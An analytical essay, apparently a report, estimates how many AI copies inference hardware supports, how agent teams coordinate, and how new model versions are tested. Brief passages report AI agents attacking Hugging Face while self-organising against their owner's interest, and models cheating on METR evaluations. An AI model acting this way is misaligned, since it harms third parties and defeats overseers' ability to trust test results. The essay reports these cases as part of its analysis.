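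Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) works through an example with Kimi K2.6, a trillion-parameter open model from Moonshot AI, on a rack of 72 Nvidia GB200 chips. The weights take up 500 GB and the rack can read 576,000 GB a second, so one pass through the weights takes 0.87 milliseconds. Every copy on the rack can share that pass. Each copy adds only the time to read its own cache, which is under 0.3 GB for a context of about 8,000 tokens. If B copies each write 1,000 tokens, then

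time to move the data = 868 + 0.5 × B milliseconds

time to do the arithmetic = 1.5 × B milliseconds

The chips can do both at once, so the slower of the two determines the total time. A single copy needs 0.87 seconds. With 869 copies the two times are equal, at 1.3 seconds. The rack then produces 869 times as much text as it would with a single copy, and takes one and a half times as long. Beyond 869 copies, arithmetic is the limit, and adding copies only slows down the others.

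A copy running alone therefore uses under 0.2 percent of what the rack could produce. An owner with many tasks to run at once gets far more output from the same chips than one with only a few requests at a time.

While the chips wait for memory, serving software can use their spare arithmetic capacity to process the next users' requests. A small model can also guess several tokens ahead for the large one to check in a single pass, which raises total output by 1.6 to 2 times. Epoch AI then adjusted its calculation to fit 111 real test runs, in which chips reached about 65 percent of their rated arithmetic speed and 30 percent of their rated memory speed. This lowered the estimate for the rack to 400,000 tokens a second.

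Long contexts sharply reduce the number of copies that hardware can run. Epoch AI estimated how many output tokens the world's 3.4 million GB200 and GB300 chips could have produced at the end of 2025, for three lengths of request. Each chip is equivalent to about 2.5 H100s, so together they equal about 8.6 million H100s. OpenAI's inference hardware, at 870,000 H100 equivalents, is about a tenth of that. A tenth of the estimated output therefore gives a second estimate of how many workers OpenAI could run, and this one accounts for memory.

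| Input tokens per request | World output, tokens a second | A tenth of it, tokens a day | Workers, at 2.7 million tokens a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 | 20 billion | 173 trillion | 64 million |
| 25,000 | 6 billion | 52 trillion | 19 million |
| 128,000 | 500 million | 4.3 trillion | 1.6 million |

The earlier figure of 12.5 million falls inside this range. But the top of the range is 40 times the bottom, and the bottom row may be the relevant one for an agent that has been working on the same accounts all day. OpenAI's models also probably need more hardware per copy than Kimi K2.6, which would lower every row. However, a well-run service can reuse most of an agent's cache from one step to the next. According to SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, the service then has to send each conversation to the machine that holds its cache, and move caches to slower memory when they no longer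 fit in fast memory.

Memory also makes the H100 equivalent a poor unit for counting copies. Epoch AI's *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* (2026) defines it by peak arithmetic alone. In the best case SemiAnalysis tested, newer GB300 racks reached 65 times the performance of H100s at the same precision, far more than their advantage in arithmetic. Mujtaba reports a 20-fold gain over the H100's generation in *NVIDIA GB300 Dominates Agentic AI Workloads With 20x Performance Leap Over Hopper*, using a benchmark that counts how many active agents a system can support. According to Epoch AI, capacity for running agents grew 4.6 times in the year to late 2026, while arithmetic capacity grew 2.6 times, so a forecaster who counts only H100 equivalents will underestimate how fast fleets can grow.

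Some chips sit idle because they take time to install. Manufacturers had sold about 20 million H100 equivalents by the end of 2025. Epoch AI estimates that about 16 million of these were running if installation took one quarter, and only 12 million if it took two. Demand also varies by the hour. In 2026 Anthropic cut its customers' quotas at busy times and offered them incentives to use its models at other times, so it was short of chips at some hours and had spare capacity at others. An owner whose work can wait for quiet hours can run more workers on the same hardware than one whose customers all want answers at the same time.

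### Why the training cluster can run so many copies

A company that has just finished training a model already has the hardware to run many copies of it. During training, the chips do about six operations per weight for each token of text: two to process the token and four to work out how to adjust the weights. Inference needs only the first two. So in the time a cluster takes to train on one token, it could process three by inference. This ratio doesn't depend on the model's size, because doubling the number of weights doubles the computing needed for both training and inference.

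In practice, training uses more of the chips' peak speed than inference does. In *Compute Forecast*, published with the scenario AI 2027, Dean (2025) assumes that training reaches 40 percent of peak speed. If inference reaches 12 percent, the cluster can generate 3 × 12 / 40 = 0.9 times as many tokens a day as it trained on. A cluster that trained on 15 trillion tokens in 100 days could then generate 135 billion a day, enough for 50,000 workers at 2.7 million tokens each, or 560,000 at the speed of human thought.

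Tom Davidson, then at Open Philanthropy, did a similar calculation for GPT-4. He estimated that the training run used 3 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations over 115 days, or 3 × 10<sup>18</sup> a second. At 10<sup>12</sup> operations per token, the same chips could generate 3 million tokens a second, enough to run 300,000 copies at 10 tokens a second each. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has predicted "millions" of copies for a future model.

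Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, pointed out that such numbers depend on how the developer made the model capable, such as by training it with more computing power or by letting it reason for longer on each task. If a model needs 100 times as much inference per task, the same chips can run only 1 percent as many copies at the same speed, or the same number of copies with each taking 100 times as long. Either way, a fleet that did the work of 12.5 million workers would now do the work of 125,000.

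Improving a model through extra training leaves room for more copies than getting the same improvement through extra inference. Ord's rule of thumb is that a tenfold increase in inference is worth 0.7 of a tenfold increase in training, so 100 times the inference is worth about 25 times the training. The standard training recipe, described in the appendix to *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, increases model size and the amount of training text by the same factor. With 25 times the training, the model would be five times bigger, and each token would take five times as much computing. The old cluster could run a fifth as many copies of this model, compared with a hundredth as many if each copy of the original used 100 times the inference. If the developer built a cluster 25 times larger for the training, that cluster could run five times as many copies of the bigger model as the old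 cluster could run of the original.

An owner does not have to use long reasoning on every task. Ord notes that a hard mathematics problem might get 1,000 times the normal amount of inference compute while simple questions get none extra. If one task in ten needs 100 times the normal amount and the rest need the normal amount, the average task uses 10.9 times as much compute, almost all of it because of the hard tasks. The fleet then completes about 9 percent as many tasks as it would if every task needed the normal amount.

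GPT-5 already shows some of this effect. A person thinks at a rate of about 30,000 tokens an hour, while GPT-5 used 100,000 to 1 million tokens on METR's one-hour tasks, or 3 to 33 times as many.

### Earlier forecasts and what followed

Forecasts made in 2024 show how much the counts can differ between methods. One forecast applied the brain method to the expected size of training runs and predicted 28,000 workers for 2025 and 112,000 for 2026. Epoch AI's estimate of OpenAI's inference compute suggests that the company had enough hardware for about 116,000 in October 2025, roughly a year earlier than forecast.

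Another 2024 forecast started from ChatGPT's traffic, which it estimated at 9 million tokens a second, and scaled it up with the growth of training runs. That gave 9 trillion tokens a day for 2025, about half of Epoch AI's later figure of 19 trillion. The forecast's 7.8 million workers came close to Epoch AI's 7 million only by luck, because its low token count was offset by allotting each worker 1.15 million tokens a day instead of 2.7 million. For 2030, the two methods gave 22 million and 6.1 billion workers.

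The hardware figures in Dean's April 2025 forecast for AI 2027 have held up well. Dean expected the leading AI company to average 1 million H100 equivalents over 2025. By Epoch AI's estimates, OpenAI began the year with 386,000 and ended it with 1.74 million, an average of slightly over 1 million. Dean also expected the world's total to reach 18 million by the end of 2025, and manufacturers had sold roughly 20 million by then. Growth has been faster than the 2.25 times a year he forecast. The world's total roughly tripled in 2025, and in October 2026 Epoch AI's *Data Insights* put growth in the computing power of chips sold each quarter at about 2.5 times a year.

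Dean's copy counts are harder to check, since they begin with the first quarter of 2027. He expects the leading company to run 300,000 copies for AI research then, each writing 230 tokens a second, on only 6 percent of its hardware. Together they would write 6 trillion tokens a day, equivalent to 25 million workers at the speed of human thought, or 2.2 million at GPT-5's rate. By the end of 2027, he expects 600,000 copies at 430 tokens a second, though his summary gives a million copies. For all these figures, he assumes that the company will have its own inference chips, with twice the H100's ratio of memory speed to arithmetic speed.

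Dean's forecast also implies that running copies faster lowers their total output. With 1,000 of these chips running a model of 10 trillion parameters, the company could run 440,000 copies at 45 tokens a second, or 1,000 copies at 1,350 tokens a second. Each fast copy would write 30 times as quickly, but their combined output would be only a fifteenth as much, because each pass through the weights would serve far fewer copies. Ord's exchange of more copies for faster ones is therefore only roughly even. An owner might still choose speed when each step of the work depends on the one before.

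### The input that moves the answer most

The table lists plausible ranges for the inputs to the OpenAI count. The low figure for inference's share comes from Epoch AI's *Can AI companies become profitable?*

| Input | Plausible range | High end ÷ low end |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens for one worker's day | 240,000 to 8 million | 33 |
| Operations per token | 100 to 600 billion | 6 |
| Share of peak speed reached | 5% to 30% | 6 |
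| OpenAI's hardware, end of 2025 | 1.25 to 2.19 million | 1.8 |
| Share used for inference | 40% to 50% | 1.25 |

The estimated number of copies depends far more on the number of tokens in a day's work than on any other input except context length. Context length can matter just as much because it determines how close the chips get to their peak performance. Both inputs depend on the job. Better data on chips will not help much, because the hardware is already the best-known part of the calculation.

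Companies' own usage offers a rough check. Meta's 85,000 employees used 60 trillion tokens in one month, which Epoch AI converts to about 1 million output tokens per employee per day. Some engineers at Apple may reportedly spend up to 300 dollars a day on tokens, enough for about 5 million output tokens from Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7. Both figures fall within METR's range of 0.8 to 8 million. But those employees were still doing their jobs, so the figures show how much AI a person can use, not how much it takes to replace one. The bookkeeping company could estimate the amount needed to replace a bookkeeper by giving the model one bookkeeper's invoices for the day and counting the tokens.

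## From the number of copies to the work they get done

A thousand copies of the bookkeeping model, each keeping the books of a different shop, come close to doing a thousand times the work of one, because none of them needs anything from the others. A thousand copies working on the accounts of one large company do far less, because some have to wait for others and many make the same mistakes.

### Steps that have to wait

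Suppose one copy needs 100 hours to close a large company's books. Ninety-five of those hours are spent on invoices, which any number of copies can share. The other five are spent on steps that must be done in order, such as correcting the totals and then working out the tax on them. With 1,000 copies, the invoices take 5.7 minutes but the other steps still take five hours, so the whole job gets done 19.6 times faster.

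The computer architect Gene Amdahl described this limit in 1967, for machines with several processors. If a share s of the work has to happen in order, and n copies split the rest evenly, then

speed-up = 1 / (s + (1 − s)/n)

As the number of copies, n, grows, the speed-up approaches 1/s, where s is the serial share of the work. If 5 percent of the work is serial, the limit is 20. Twenty copies give a speed-up of 10.3 and a hundred give 16.8, but going from 100 to 1,000 adds less than three. The owner may still be able to use the extra 900 by lending them to other clients while the serial part runs. Amdahl's law limits how soon one job finishes, but it limits a fleet's total output only when the fleet has too few jobs.

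Sometimes the serial step is in the tools. Cursor, which makes coding software, found that Git, the usual program for tracking changes to code, locks shared files in a way that suits one developer but not hundreds of agents. Its agents peaked at roughly 1,000 saved changes an hour on Git. Cursor then wrote a replacement from scratch, and its new system peaks at about 1,000 changes a second.

Teams also lose time to messages and duplicated work, which Amdahl's formula leaves out. Economists often represent all these losses with one exponent, λ, so that n workers finish a job n<sup>λ</sup> times as fast as one. Ord, quoted in Understanding AI's *Why agent swarms could be the next "scaling law"*, estimates a λ of 0.5 to 0.7 for swarms of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, similar to the figures for human teams. At those values, 1,000 copies finish a job 32 to 126 times as fast as one copy. At 0.6, they finish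 it 63 times as fast, but their combined working hours are 16 times what one copy would need.

### Copies that make the same mistakes

Now suppose all 1,000 copies estimate the value of a company's unsold stock, and the owner averages their answers. Independent errors would mostly cancel. But the copies have the same weights, so their errors tend to go in the same direction.

If each copy's error has variance σ<sup>2</sup>, and the errors of any two copies have correlation ρ, the average has variance σ<sup>2</sup>(1 + (n − 1)ρ)/n. The average of m independent estimates would have variance σ<sup>2</sup>/m. Setting the two equal gives the number of independent opinions that the copies are worth:

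effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

If the errors of n copies have a correlation of ρ, the copies are worth n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent opinions. With n = 1,000 and ρ = 0.3, this is 1,000 / 300.7, or about 3.3. Ten copies are worth 2.7, so the other 990 add about 0.6. The formula is the same as Amdahl's law, with ρ in place of s, the serial fraction of a job. You can see this by multiplying the top and bottom of Amdahl's fraction by n. As n grows, the speedup of a job that is 5 percent serial approaches 20, and so does the number of independent opinions from a panel whose errors have a correlation of 0.05.

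The 0.3 is an illustration, but an owner can measure ρ with questions whose answers are known. If the model gets 20 percent of them wrong, two copies with independent errors would both be wrong on 4 percent. If the actual copies are both wrong on 8.8 percent, then ρ = (0.088 − 0.04) / (0.2 × 0.8) = 0.3. The same test works on two different models. Adding a second developer's model to the panel helps only if it fails on different questions.

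This objection is as old as the 2012 argument. A commenter on Muehlhauser's *Draft of Muehlhauser & Salamon, 'Intelligence Explosion'* expected copies with the same interests to follow up the same references and neglect the same lines of research, so "a billion einsteins might ignore quantum physics". Letting the copies talk to each other can make this worse. *Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier findings that agents conform more to a larger majority, and that teams settle on a compromise worse than what their best member could do.

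### When one right answer is enough

If the owner can check the answers, one correct copy is enough, even when most copies are wrong. Suppose a company's books are off by 12 dollars, and each copy has a 1 percent chance of finding the cause. An answer is easy to check because correcting the real error makes the books balance. The chance that at least one of a hundred independent attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.99<sup>100</sup>, or 63 percent, and with a thousand attempts success is almost certain. If those thousand copies voted instead, the roughly ten that found the cause would lose to the other 990.

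Adding copies still doesn't help with blind spots they all share. Suppose each copy has a 2 percent chance on half of such problems and no chance on the rest. The average is still 1 percent, but whether there are a thousand copies or a million, they will solve only half of the problems.

Many jobs have a score, such as the speed of a program, instead of a right answer, and the owner keeps the best attempt. If the scores follow a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the expected best of N attempts is μ + σa<sub>N</sub>. The multiplier a<sub>N</sub> is 1.54 for 10 attempts, 2.51 for 100 and 3.24 for 1,000. On a machine-learning task where Wang and colleagues measured a mean of 52.1 and a standard deviation of 11.8, the formula predicts a best score of about 70 from 10 agents, 82 from 100 and 90 from 1,000. Going from 100 agents to 1,000 adds about 9 points, about half the gain from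 going from one agent to 10.

### Small teams, large teams and lone agents

Wang and colleagues tested whether agents do better alone or in teams on 12 long tasks where a program can score every attempt. The tasks included writing fast GPU code, formalising a proof and exploiting a flaw in a browser. For each task, the researchers ran about 100 agents alone and ten teams of ten. Each agent ran the open model Qwen3.8-27B for 12 hours. Team members could read and post on a shared forum but had no manager or assigned roles.

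Both setups used 100 agents, and the best of the ten teams beat the best lone agent on 10 of the 12 tasks. The teams scored 27 percent higher on average across all 12. The widest gap was on the proof, where the best team scored 54.8 out of 100 and the best lone agent scored 19.0.

The researchers also tried a single team of 100 on four of the tasks. It did worse than the ten small teams every time, by 8 to 30 percent, and worse than a team of 64. Copying probably explains much of this. In one run, six of eight teammates resubmitted a colleague's new best solution within ten minutes. Such copying spreads a good idea quickly in a small team, but in a team of 100 it can leave nobody working on a different one. The evidence on large teams is limited, with one to five runs for each size. The forum's index also listed only new and unread posts for the two largest sizes, so a better forum might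 have improved their results.

On three tasks, Wang and colleagues replaced the forum with a manager, an agent that assigned the work and collected reports. The managed teams did worse than the forum teams and even the lone agents. On one of the tasks, the best of ten managed teams scored 68.4, while the average team without a manager scored 76.5. The workers had to wait for the manager, which made its work a serial step of the kind described in Amdahl's law.

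Teams also did better in other experiments, though explanations for the gain differ. *Scaling Discovery through Test-Time Communication* (2026) tested agents on ARC-AGI-3, a set of games whose rules the player has to work out. Three agents that shared their findings solved as many games as 13 working separately, and five solved as many as 33. Agents that never talk will mostly repeat each other's discoveries, so this result does not mean that five agents can do the work of 33 workers.

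In *Scaling Inference-Time Compute with Teams of Coding Agents* (2026), teams with four or five workers wrote better programs than a lone agent, but they cost more and took longer to finish. Their advantage was largest on easy tasks. In experiments by Wang and colleagues, teams had the largest advantage on tasks where lone agents rarely succeeded, so difficulty alone does not reliably predict whether a team will help.

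In Anthropic's internal tests in 2025, a lead agent with several helpers did 90.2 percent better at research questions than one agent alone, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic shares blueprint for Claude Research agent using multiple AI agents*. But the runs with several agents used about 15 times as many tokens as an ordinary chat, and the number of tokens explained about 80 percent of the differences in performance. Much of the gain may therefore have come from more computing rather than from teamwork.

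Adding agents may also speed up work without adding much ability. Understanding AI describes a test of Claude Opus 5.5 in which 100 agents were far ahead of 10 or 30 after two hours, but the smaller teams caught up when they had more time. The futurist Ramez Naam, in *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, argues that this pattern is general, and that each tenfold increase in agents raises the difficulty of the problems they can solve by a constant amount at best. The ARC-AGI-3 experiment offers a counterexample, though from only one game. A team solved the game and no lone agent ever did, so extra time does not always make up for having fewer agents.

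### The Navier–Stokes and Fermat runs

The largest published example is OpenAI's solution of the Navier–Stokes problem in September 2026. Its agents proved that the equations of fluid flow can produce infinite speeds in a finite time. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) reports that about 10,000 agents worked for 88 hours. Multiplying these figures gives 880,000 agent-hours, or about 100 agent-years, which is probably somewhat too high because OpenAI moved many of the agents onto the problem partway through. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) reported that the run cost millions of dollars and set off a dispute over credit.

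OpenAI divided the agents into groups whose members could message only each other. It asked some groups to prove that the fluid always stays smooth, and others to find a case where it does not. Meanwhile, nearly 100 agents spent about 50 hours on the Euler equations, a related problem without viscosity, and solved it. OpenAI then transferred agents from other problems to Navier–Stokes and gave them the Euler solution. Later it used its coding tool Codex to collect the most useful ideas from each group and share them among the groups, including the one that found the proof. Checking the proof by computer took another 17 hours and could not start until the proof was found.

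So OpenAI kept the groups apart long enough for them to try different things, much as Wang and colleagues did with small teams, and then pooled the results. The agents worked alone most of the time, sending 2.7 million messages in total, or about three an hour each, and writing some 48,000 tokens for every message.

Nobody knows how many of the 10,000 agents were necessary. Noam Brown, who works on multi-agent systems at OpenAI, said that 1,000 might have done nearly as well, according to Understanding AI. OpenAI had not tried it because such runs cost too much. Brown gave the multi-agent set-up less than 10 percent of the credit, and the underlying model the rest. The 100 agent-years OpenAI used could therefore be several times what the problem required.

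Anthropic had agents rewrite Andrew Wiles's 1995 proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. Anthropic reports that dozens of agents divided the work and finished it in 11 days in August 2026, proving about 29,500 intermediate theorems. Their first attempts failed because the agents lost track of the state of the project and stopped working together effectively.

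They succeeded after a switch to Prove2Me, a platform from a research group at Columbia University. It keeps a graph linking each theorem statement to those it depends on, which the agents used to decide what to prove next. Statements and proofs are in separate files, so one agent can build on a statement while another is still proving it. This removes most of the waiting, but an agent could spend days building on a false statement. Other agents therefore usually checked a statement before anyone worked on it, and Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean* notes that they caught several false ones early.

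Anthropic later repeated the job with 1,000 agents and finished in 28.7 hours, as the Russian technology site iXBT reported in *Anthropic заставила 1000 ИИ-агентов самостоятельно восстановить доказательство теоремы Ферма за 28,7 часа* (2026). One lead agent set up a shared database in the first ten minutes and assigned 16 or 17 helpers to each of 60 statements. Within half an hour, it had set aside 47 statements that the helpers thought were too hard to finish in time and moved nearly all the helpers to the remaining ten. The hardest part, the Langlands–Tunnell theorem, eventually occupied about 750 helpers, who split it into 2,418 subtasks. They finished it at hour 28.4, and the complete proof followed 18 minutes later.

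The second run was 9 times as fast. If "dozens" means about 50, it used 20 times as many agents, and it also had the advantages of a newer model, 47 lemmas left over from the first run, and a proof only a seventh as long. The second team wrote a third as many tokens in total, at about 19,000 a second compared with 6,300 for the first. So a team some 20 times larger wrote only three times as fast, presumably because many of its agents were waiting for Lean or for each other.

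### Copies with shared goals

The members of human teams also want different things. A bookkeeper may hide a mistake to protect a bonus, or keep a good client away from a colleague. In their 2012 chapter, Muehlhauser and Salamon call a set of AI copies a "copy clan" and argue that it escapes some of these conflicts if its members have the same goals. Unlike a person, a copy clan could use a hundredfold pay rise to buy a hundred times as many working hours in a day, provided its tasks can run in parallel.

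In *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, Shulman (2010) had already worked out a stronger version for brain emulations. Shulman's "superorganism" is a group of related emulations willing to sacrifice themselves for shared aims. An owner could test one saved emulation exhaustively for loyalty and then trust every copy of it. Because experience might change a copy's values, each copy would agree to be deleted after a short period of work and replaced by a fresh copy of the same saved state. Shulman also thought that fresh starts like those in Sotala's survey might multiply output severalfold on tasks that take under an hour. People who care mainly about their own survival would refuse such terms, so Shulman expected superorganisms to outcompete them.

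Robin Hanson replied in Overcoming Bias' *Shulman On Superorgs* that shared values do little to help a team coordinate. Teams with identical values can still coordinate poorly, and successful organisations tend to share values closely only on a small scale. Restarting everyone from one saved state also has the drawback that separately learned skills are hard to merge, so the version that is best on average may be worse at each task than a specialist. Hanson thought that property rights, contracts and trade could deliver most of Shulman's gains more cheaply. But he accepted that workers in the same line of work would often be copies of one intensely trained emulation, and would coordinate slightly better as a result.

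The evidence from current agents mostly supports Hanson. The agents in the failed Fermat attempts had the same goal and no careers to protect, and they still lost track of the project. They lacked a shared record of who was doing what.

The copies may also share goals that their owner does not have, so a copy clan may have few internal conflicts but a serious one with the company that pays for its hardware. In July 2026, hundreds of OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face. Understanding AI reports that they organised themselves into teams without instructions, and that some made sacrifices for the group.

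### Discounting a raw count

A forecaster who starts with 1,000 copies can choose a discount to suit the task. The third row applies if 5 percent of the work is serial, and the last applies if the correlation is 0.3.

| Kind of task | Rule | What 1,000 copies are worth |
|---|---|---|
| Separate jobs, such as the books of 1,000 shops | Count every copy | 1,000 workers |
| One project whose parts depend on each other | n<sup>λ</sup>, with λ from 0.5 to 0.7 | 32 to 126 workers |
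| One project that splits cleanly, apart from a serial part | 1 / (s + (1 − s)/n) | 20 workers |
| Many attempts at one problem, with a reliable check | μ + σa<sub>N</sub> | About twice the gain that 10 copies bring |
| A judgement that nobody can check | n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ) | 3.3 opinions |

If a project has a long serial part and needs a lot of coordination, the lower figure is safer. The fourth row can't be converted into a number of workers, because a thousand attempts at one problem produce one solution.

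Most fleets will have more than one project. If n copies divide evenly among m projects, their combined output is m × (n/m)<sup>λ</sup>. With λ at 0.6, 1,000 copies on a single project produce 63 times as much as one copy, while the same copies split into teams of ten on 100 projects produce 398 times as much. The number of separate projects may therefore matter as much as the number of copies for a fleet the size of OpenAI's, which has hardware for perhaps 12.5 million workers.

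## Testing an improved copy and putting it in place of the rest

All of these counts are for a model that doesn't change. When the developer of the bookkeeping model offers a version that may be 10 percent better, the company has to find out whether it is. It then has to replace a thousand copies while they are handling a thousand shops' accounts.

The company has to measure cost as well as skill. Cursor's coding model Composer 2.5, for example, competes largely on cost. According to *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*, an average coding task cost $0.44 with Composer 2.5 in its fast mode and $4.14 with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 at its maximum setting. Because Composer costs about a ninth as much, a customer might choose it even if it failed a few more tasks.

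### How large the test has to be

Suppose each copy closes one shop's accounts every day. The old version gets 50 percent of them right, with nothing left for a person to correct, and the new version gets 55 percent right, or 10 percent more. If each version is tested on 100 shops' accounts, the expected scores are 50 and 55, but chance typically shifts the gap between them by about 7 points. The old version would score higher in more than a fifth of such tests.

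To plan a better test, the company has to choose how often it is willing to be wrong. At a 5 percent significance level, a test of two equally good versions will report a difference only 5 percent of the time. With 80 percent power, the test will detect a real gain of the expected size 80 percent of the time. The number of tasks that each version has to attempt is then

n = [1.96 √(2m(1 − m)) + 0.842 √(a(1 − a) + b(1 − b))]<sup>2</sup> / (b − a)<sup>2</sup>

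where a and b are the two success rates and m is their average. The 1.96 comes from the significance level and the 0.842 from the power. For 50 and 55 percent, this gives (1.384 + 0.594)<sup>2</sup> / 0.0025, or about 1,565 tasks per version.

The answer depends heavily on how good the old version already is. Every row of this table is a 10 percent gain.

| Old success rate | New success rate | Tasks per version |
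|---|---|---|
| 2.5% | 2.75% | 64,200 |
| 10% | 11% | 14,750 |
| 50% | 55% | 1,565 |
| 90% | 99% | 100 |

A saving in hardware time is often easier to detect. If the hardware time for a job typically varies by 30 percent around its average, running about 140 jobs on each version is enough to detect a 10 percent cut.

The company can also run a smaller test by giving both versions the same accounts. Suppose the new version succeeds on 10 percent of accounts where the old one fails, and fails on 5 percent where the old one succeeds. The versions' results differ on only those 15 percent, and a test based on those differences needs about 470 accounts in total instead of 1,565 for each version. The company already has the old version's results, so it only has to rerun 470 of last month's accounts on the new one. At a full day each and 2.00 dollars an hour, that costs 22,560 dollars in rent. If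 the new version adds 300 dollars an hour across the fleet, the company recovers this in about three days.

### How a test can mislead

A higher average can hide a drop in performance on some kinds of work. Suppose one in ten days' accounts includes payroll. The new version raises the success rate on ordinary days from 50 to 57 percent, but lowers it on payroll days from 50 to 37 percent. The overall rate is 0.9 × 57 + 0.1 × 37 = 55 percent, the gain the company hoped for. In a test with 1,565 days' accounts, only about 157 would include payroll, and the company would miss the drop about one time in three. If the company does notice it, it should keep the old version for payroll. The mixed fleet would then get 56.3 percent of accounts right, compared with 55 percent if the company replaced every copy.

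Choosing the best of many candidates inflates the winner's score. Suppose the developer tests 100 variants on 1,565 accounts each, and every variant has a true score of 50 percent, the same as the original. Each measured score has a standard error of 1.26 points, and the best of 100 will typically be 2.51 standard errors above the mean, at around 53.2 percent. That would look like a 6 percent improvement over the original. With only 200 accounts per variant, the winner would score about 59 percent.

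In practice some variants are better than others, and part of the winner's lead is real. If the variants' true success rates have a standard deviation of 1 point, the best of 100 will appear to be about 4 points ahead, but its true lead will average only 1.6. The developer can correct for this by retesting the winner on accounts not used to choose it. Retesting matters for Sotala's idea of making thousands of modified copies and keeping the best, because the more variants are tested, the more luck tends to inflate the best score.

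Even a large, careful test is of little use if its score doesn't track the work customers pay for. In February 2026 OpenAI stopped reporting results on SWE-bench Verified, then the industry's standard coding test. Notes from the Circus' *The Automated Understudy* reports that OpenAI found serious flaws in 59.4 percent of the problems it examined, and that the leading models could reproduce some of the original solutions from memory. OpenAI recommended a successor, SWE-bench Pro, but withdrew the recommendation in July because about 30 percent of the new test's tasks were broken too. The best scores on SWE-bench Pro had risen from 23.3 to 80.3 percent in the eight months before the withdrawal.

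Models also cheat on tests. METR estimated how long a software task GPT-5.6 Sol could complete half the time. The estimate was 11.3 hours if runs with cheating counted as failures, 71 hours if they were excluded, and over 270 hours if they counted as successes. METR considered none of the three robust. Even without cheating, estimates near the top of a test's range can be very imprecise. METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was 12 hours, but Lee (2026) points out in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that the confidence interval ran from 5 to 66 hours, because the model could already solve some of the hardest tasks in the set.

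The testing software can affect a score more than the model does. The Decoder's *AI benchmarks are broken and the industry keeps using them anyway* describes an Epoch AI analysis in which one model's score on a science test ranged from 74 to 80 percent depending on the settings. Changing only the software that gives the model its tools moved coding scores by up to 11 points for GPT-5 and 15 for Kimi K2 Thinking. An owner looking for a 5-point gain therefore has to test both versions in the same software, preferably the software used in production.

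### How large recent gains have been

A benchmark built from paid work should come closer to measuring earnings. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) collected 240 projects that professionals had already completed, most of them bought from freelancers, in fields such as game development, architecture and data analysis. The median project had taken a person 11.5 hours and cost 200 dollars. AI agents received the same brief and files, and three people judged whether a reasonable client would accept the result as at least as good as the professional's. In October 2025 the best agent, Manus, succeeded on 2.5 percent of the projects. In November 2026 Anthropic reported 41.3 percent for Claude Fable 5.2.

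But agents can rank differently by success rate than by the dollar value of their completed work. The six projects Manus completed were worth $1,720 out of a possible $143,991, or 1.2 percent, because it succeeded on the cheaper ones. Grok 4 completed more projects than GPT-5, but its successes were worth $858 and GPT-5's were worth $1,180. These amounts are what people had charged for the work and leave out the cost of running the agent, so they give only the numerator of the ratio.

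The index can detect large improvements but not 10 percent ones. Distinguishing 41.3 percent from 45.4 percent would require testing each version on about 2,260 projects, more than nine times as many as the index has. Mazeika and colleagues report that each judgement took 11.4 minutes on average, so grading both versions with three judges per project would take nearly 2,600 hours of judges' time.

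Comparing versions by earnings instead of success rate takes a far larger test, because a few expensive projects can account for much of the total. The average project in the index cost 633 dollars, over three times the median. If prices follow a lognormal distribution with that mean and median, an owner whose model succeeds half the time would need around 30,000 projects per version to detect a 10 percent rise in earnings, 19 times as many as to detect a 10 percent rise in the success rate.

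Progress looks even faster when measured by the cost of reaching a fixed score. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) tracks the cheapest model that could reach a given score at each date. In January 2025, scoring 75 percent on a test of PhD-level science cost about 30 cents a question. Under 18 months later, it cost 0.04 cents. Across five benchmarks covering mathematics, science and games of skill, the cost of a given score fell by an average of 13-fold a year.

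That rate implies a 10 percent gain every ln(1.1) / ln(13) = 0.037 years, or about two weeks. In the 2012 argument, such a gain is a one-time event, but at this pace an owner who took a month to test each version would always be about two versions behind.

*The Price of Progress* (2025) also estimated how fast the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls, but found only a 5- to 10-fold drop a year. Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, tracked the posted prices of 3,208 models from 86 providers and found that the quality-adjusted price fell by 0.73 log points a year, or roughly half.

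| What the researchers measured | Fall in one year | Time for a 10 percent gain |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of a score when models first reach it (Roodman and Bye) | 75-fold | 8 days |
| The same, averaged over all ages of score | 13-fold | 14 days |
| The same, two years after models first reach it | 4.7-fold | 22 days |
| Cost of a given score (*The Price of Progress*) | 5- to 10-fold | 15 to 22 days |
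| Posted price, adjusted for quality (Zhu) | 2.1-fold | 48 days |
| Price of a completed task (Zhu) | None | – |

Much of the gap comes from which prices the researchers counted. Roodman and Bye followed the best bargain at each date, which a customer gets only by switching whenever something cheaper appears. Zhu looked at the whole market, including models few sensible buyers would choose. Zhu's last figure is zero because newer models reason at greater length, so the number of tokens per task rose faster than the price per token fell.

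Token use can also fall. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra cost less than a third as much per task as GPT-6 Astra on a test of professional assignments, while scoring 5.2 points higher. OpenAI had cut its token prices by only 20 percent, so the new model must have used well under half as many tokens. Comparing token prices alone would have shown only a small part of the improvement.

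GPT-6.2 Sol matched GPT-6 Astra's overall benchmark score at about 15 percent of the cost per task, according to the testing firm Artificial Analysis. Earnings per hardware dollar would rise 6.7-fold if the whole saving came from using less hardware and customers paid the same as before, but neither assumption is safe. The 15 percent figure is based on OpenAI's prices, and a company can lower its prices by accepting a thinner margin or spending investors' money, without getting more work from its chips. A lower price also reduces what each copy earns. Somebody still has to check the work, and that costs the same however low the model's price is. Roodman and Bye themselves call benchmarks an imperfect proxy for what AI costs in the market.

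### Releasing a new version in stages

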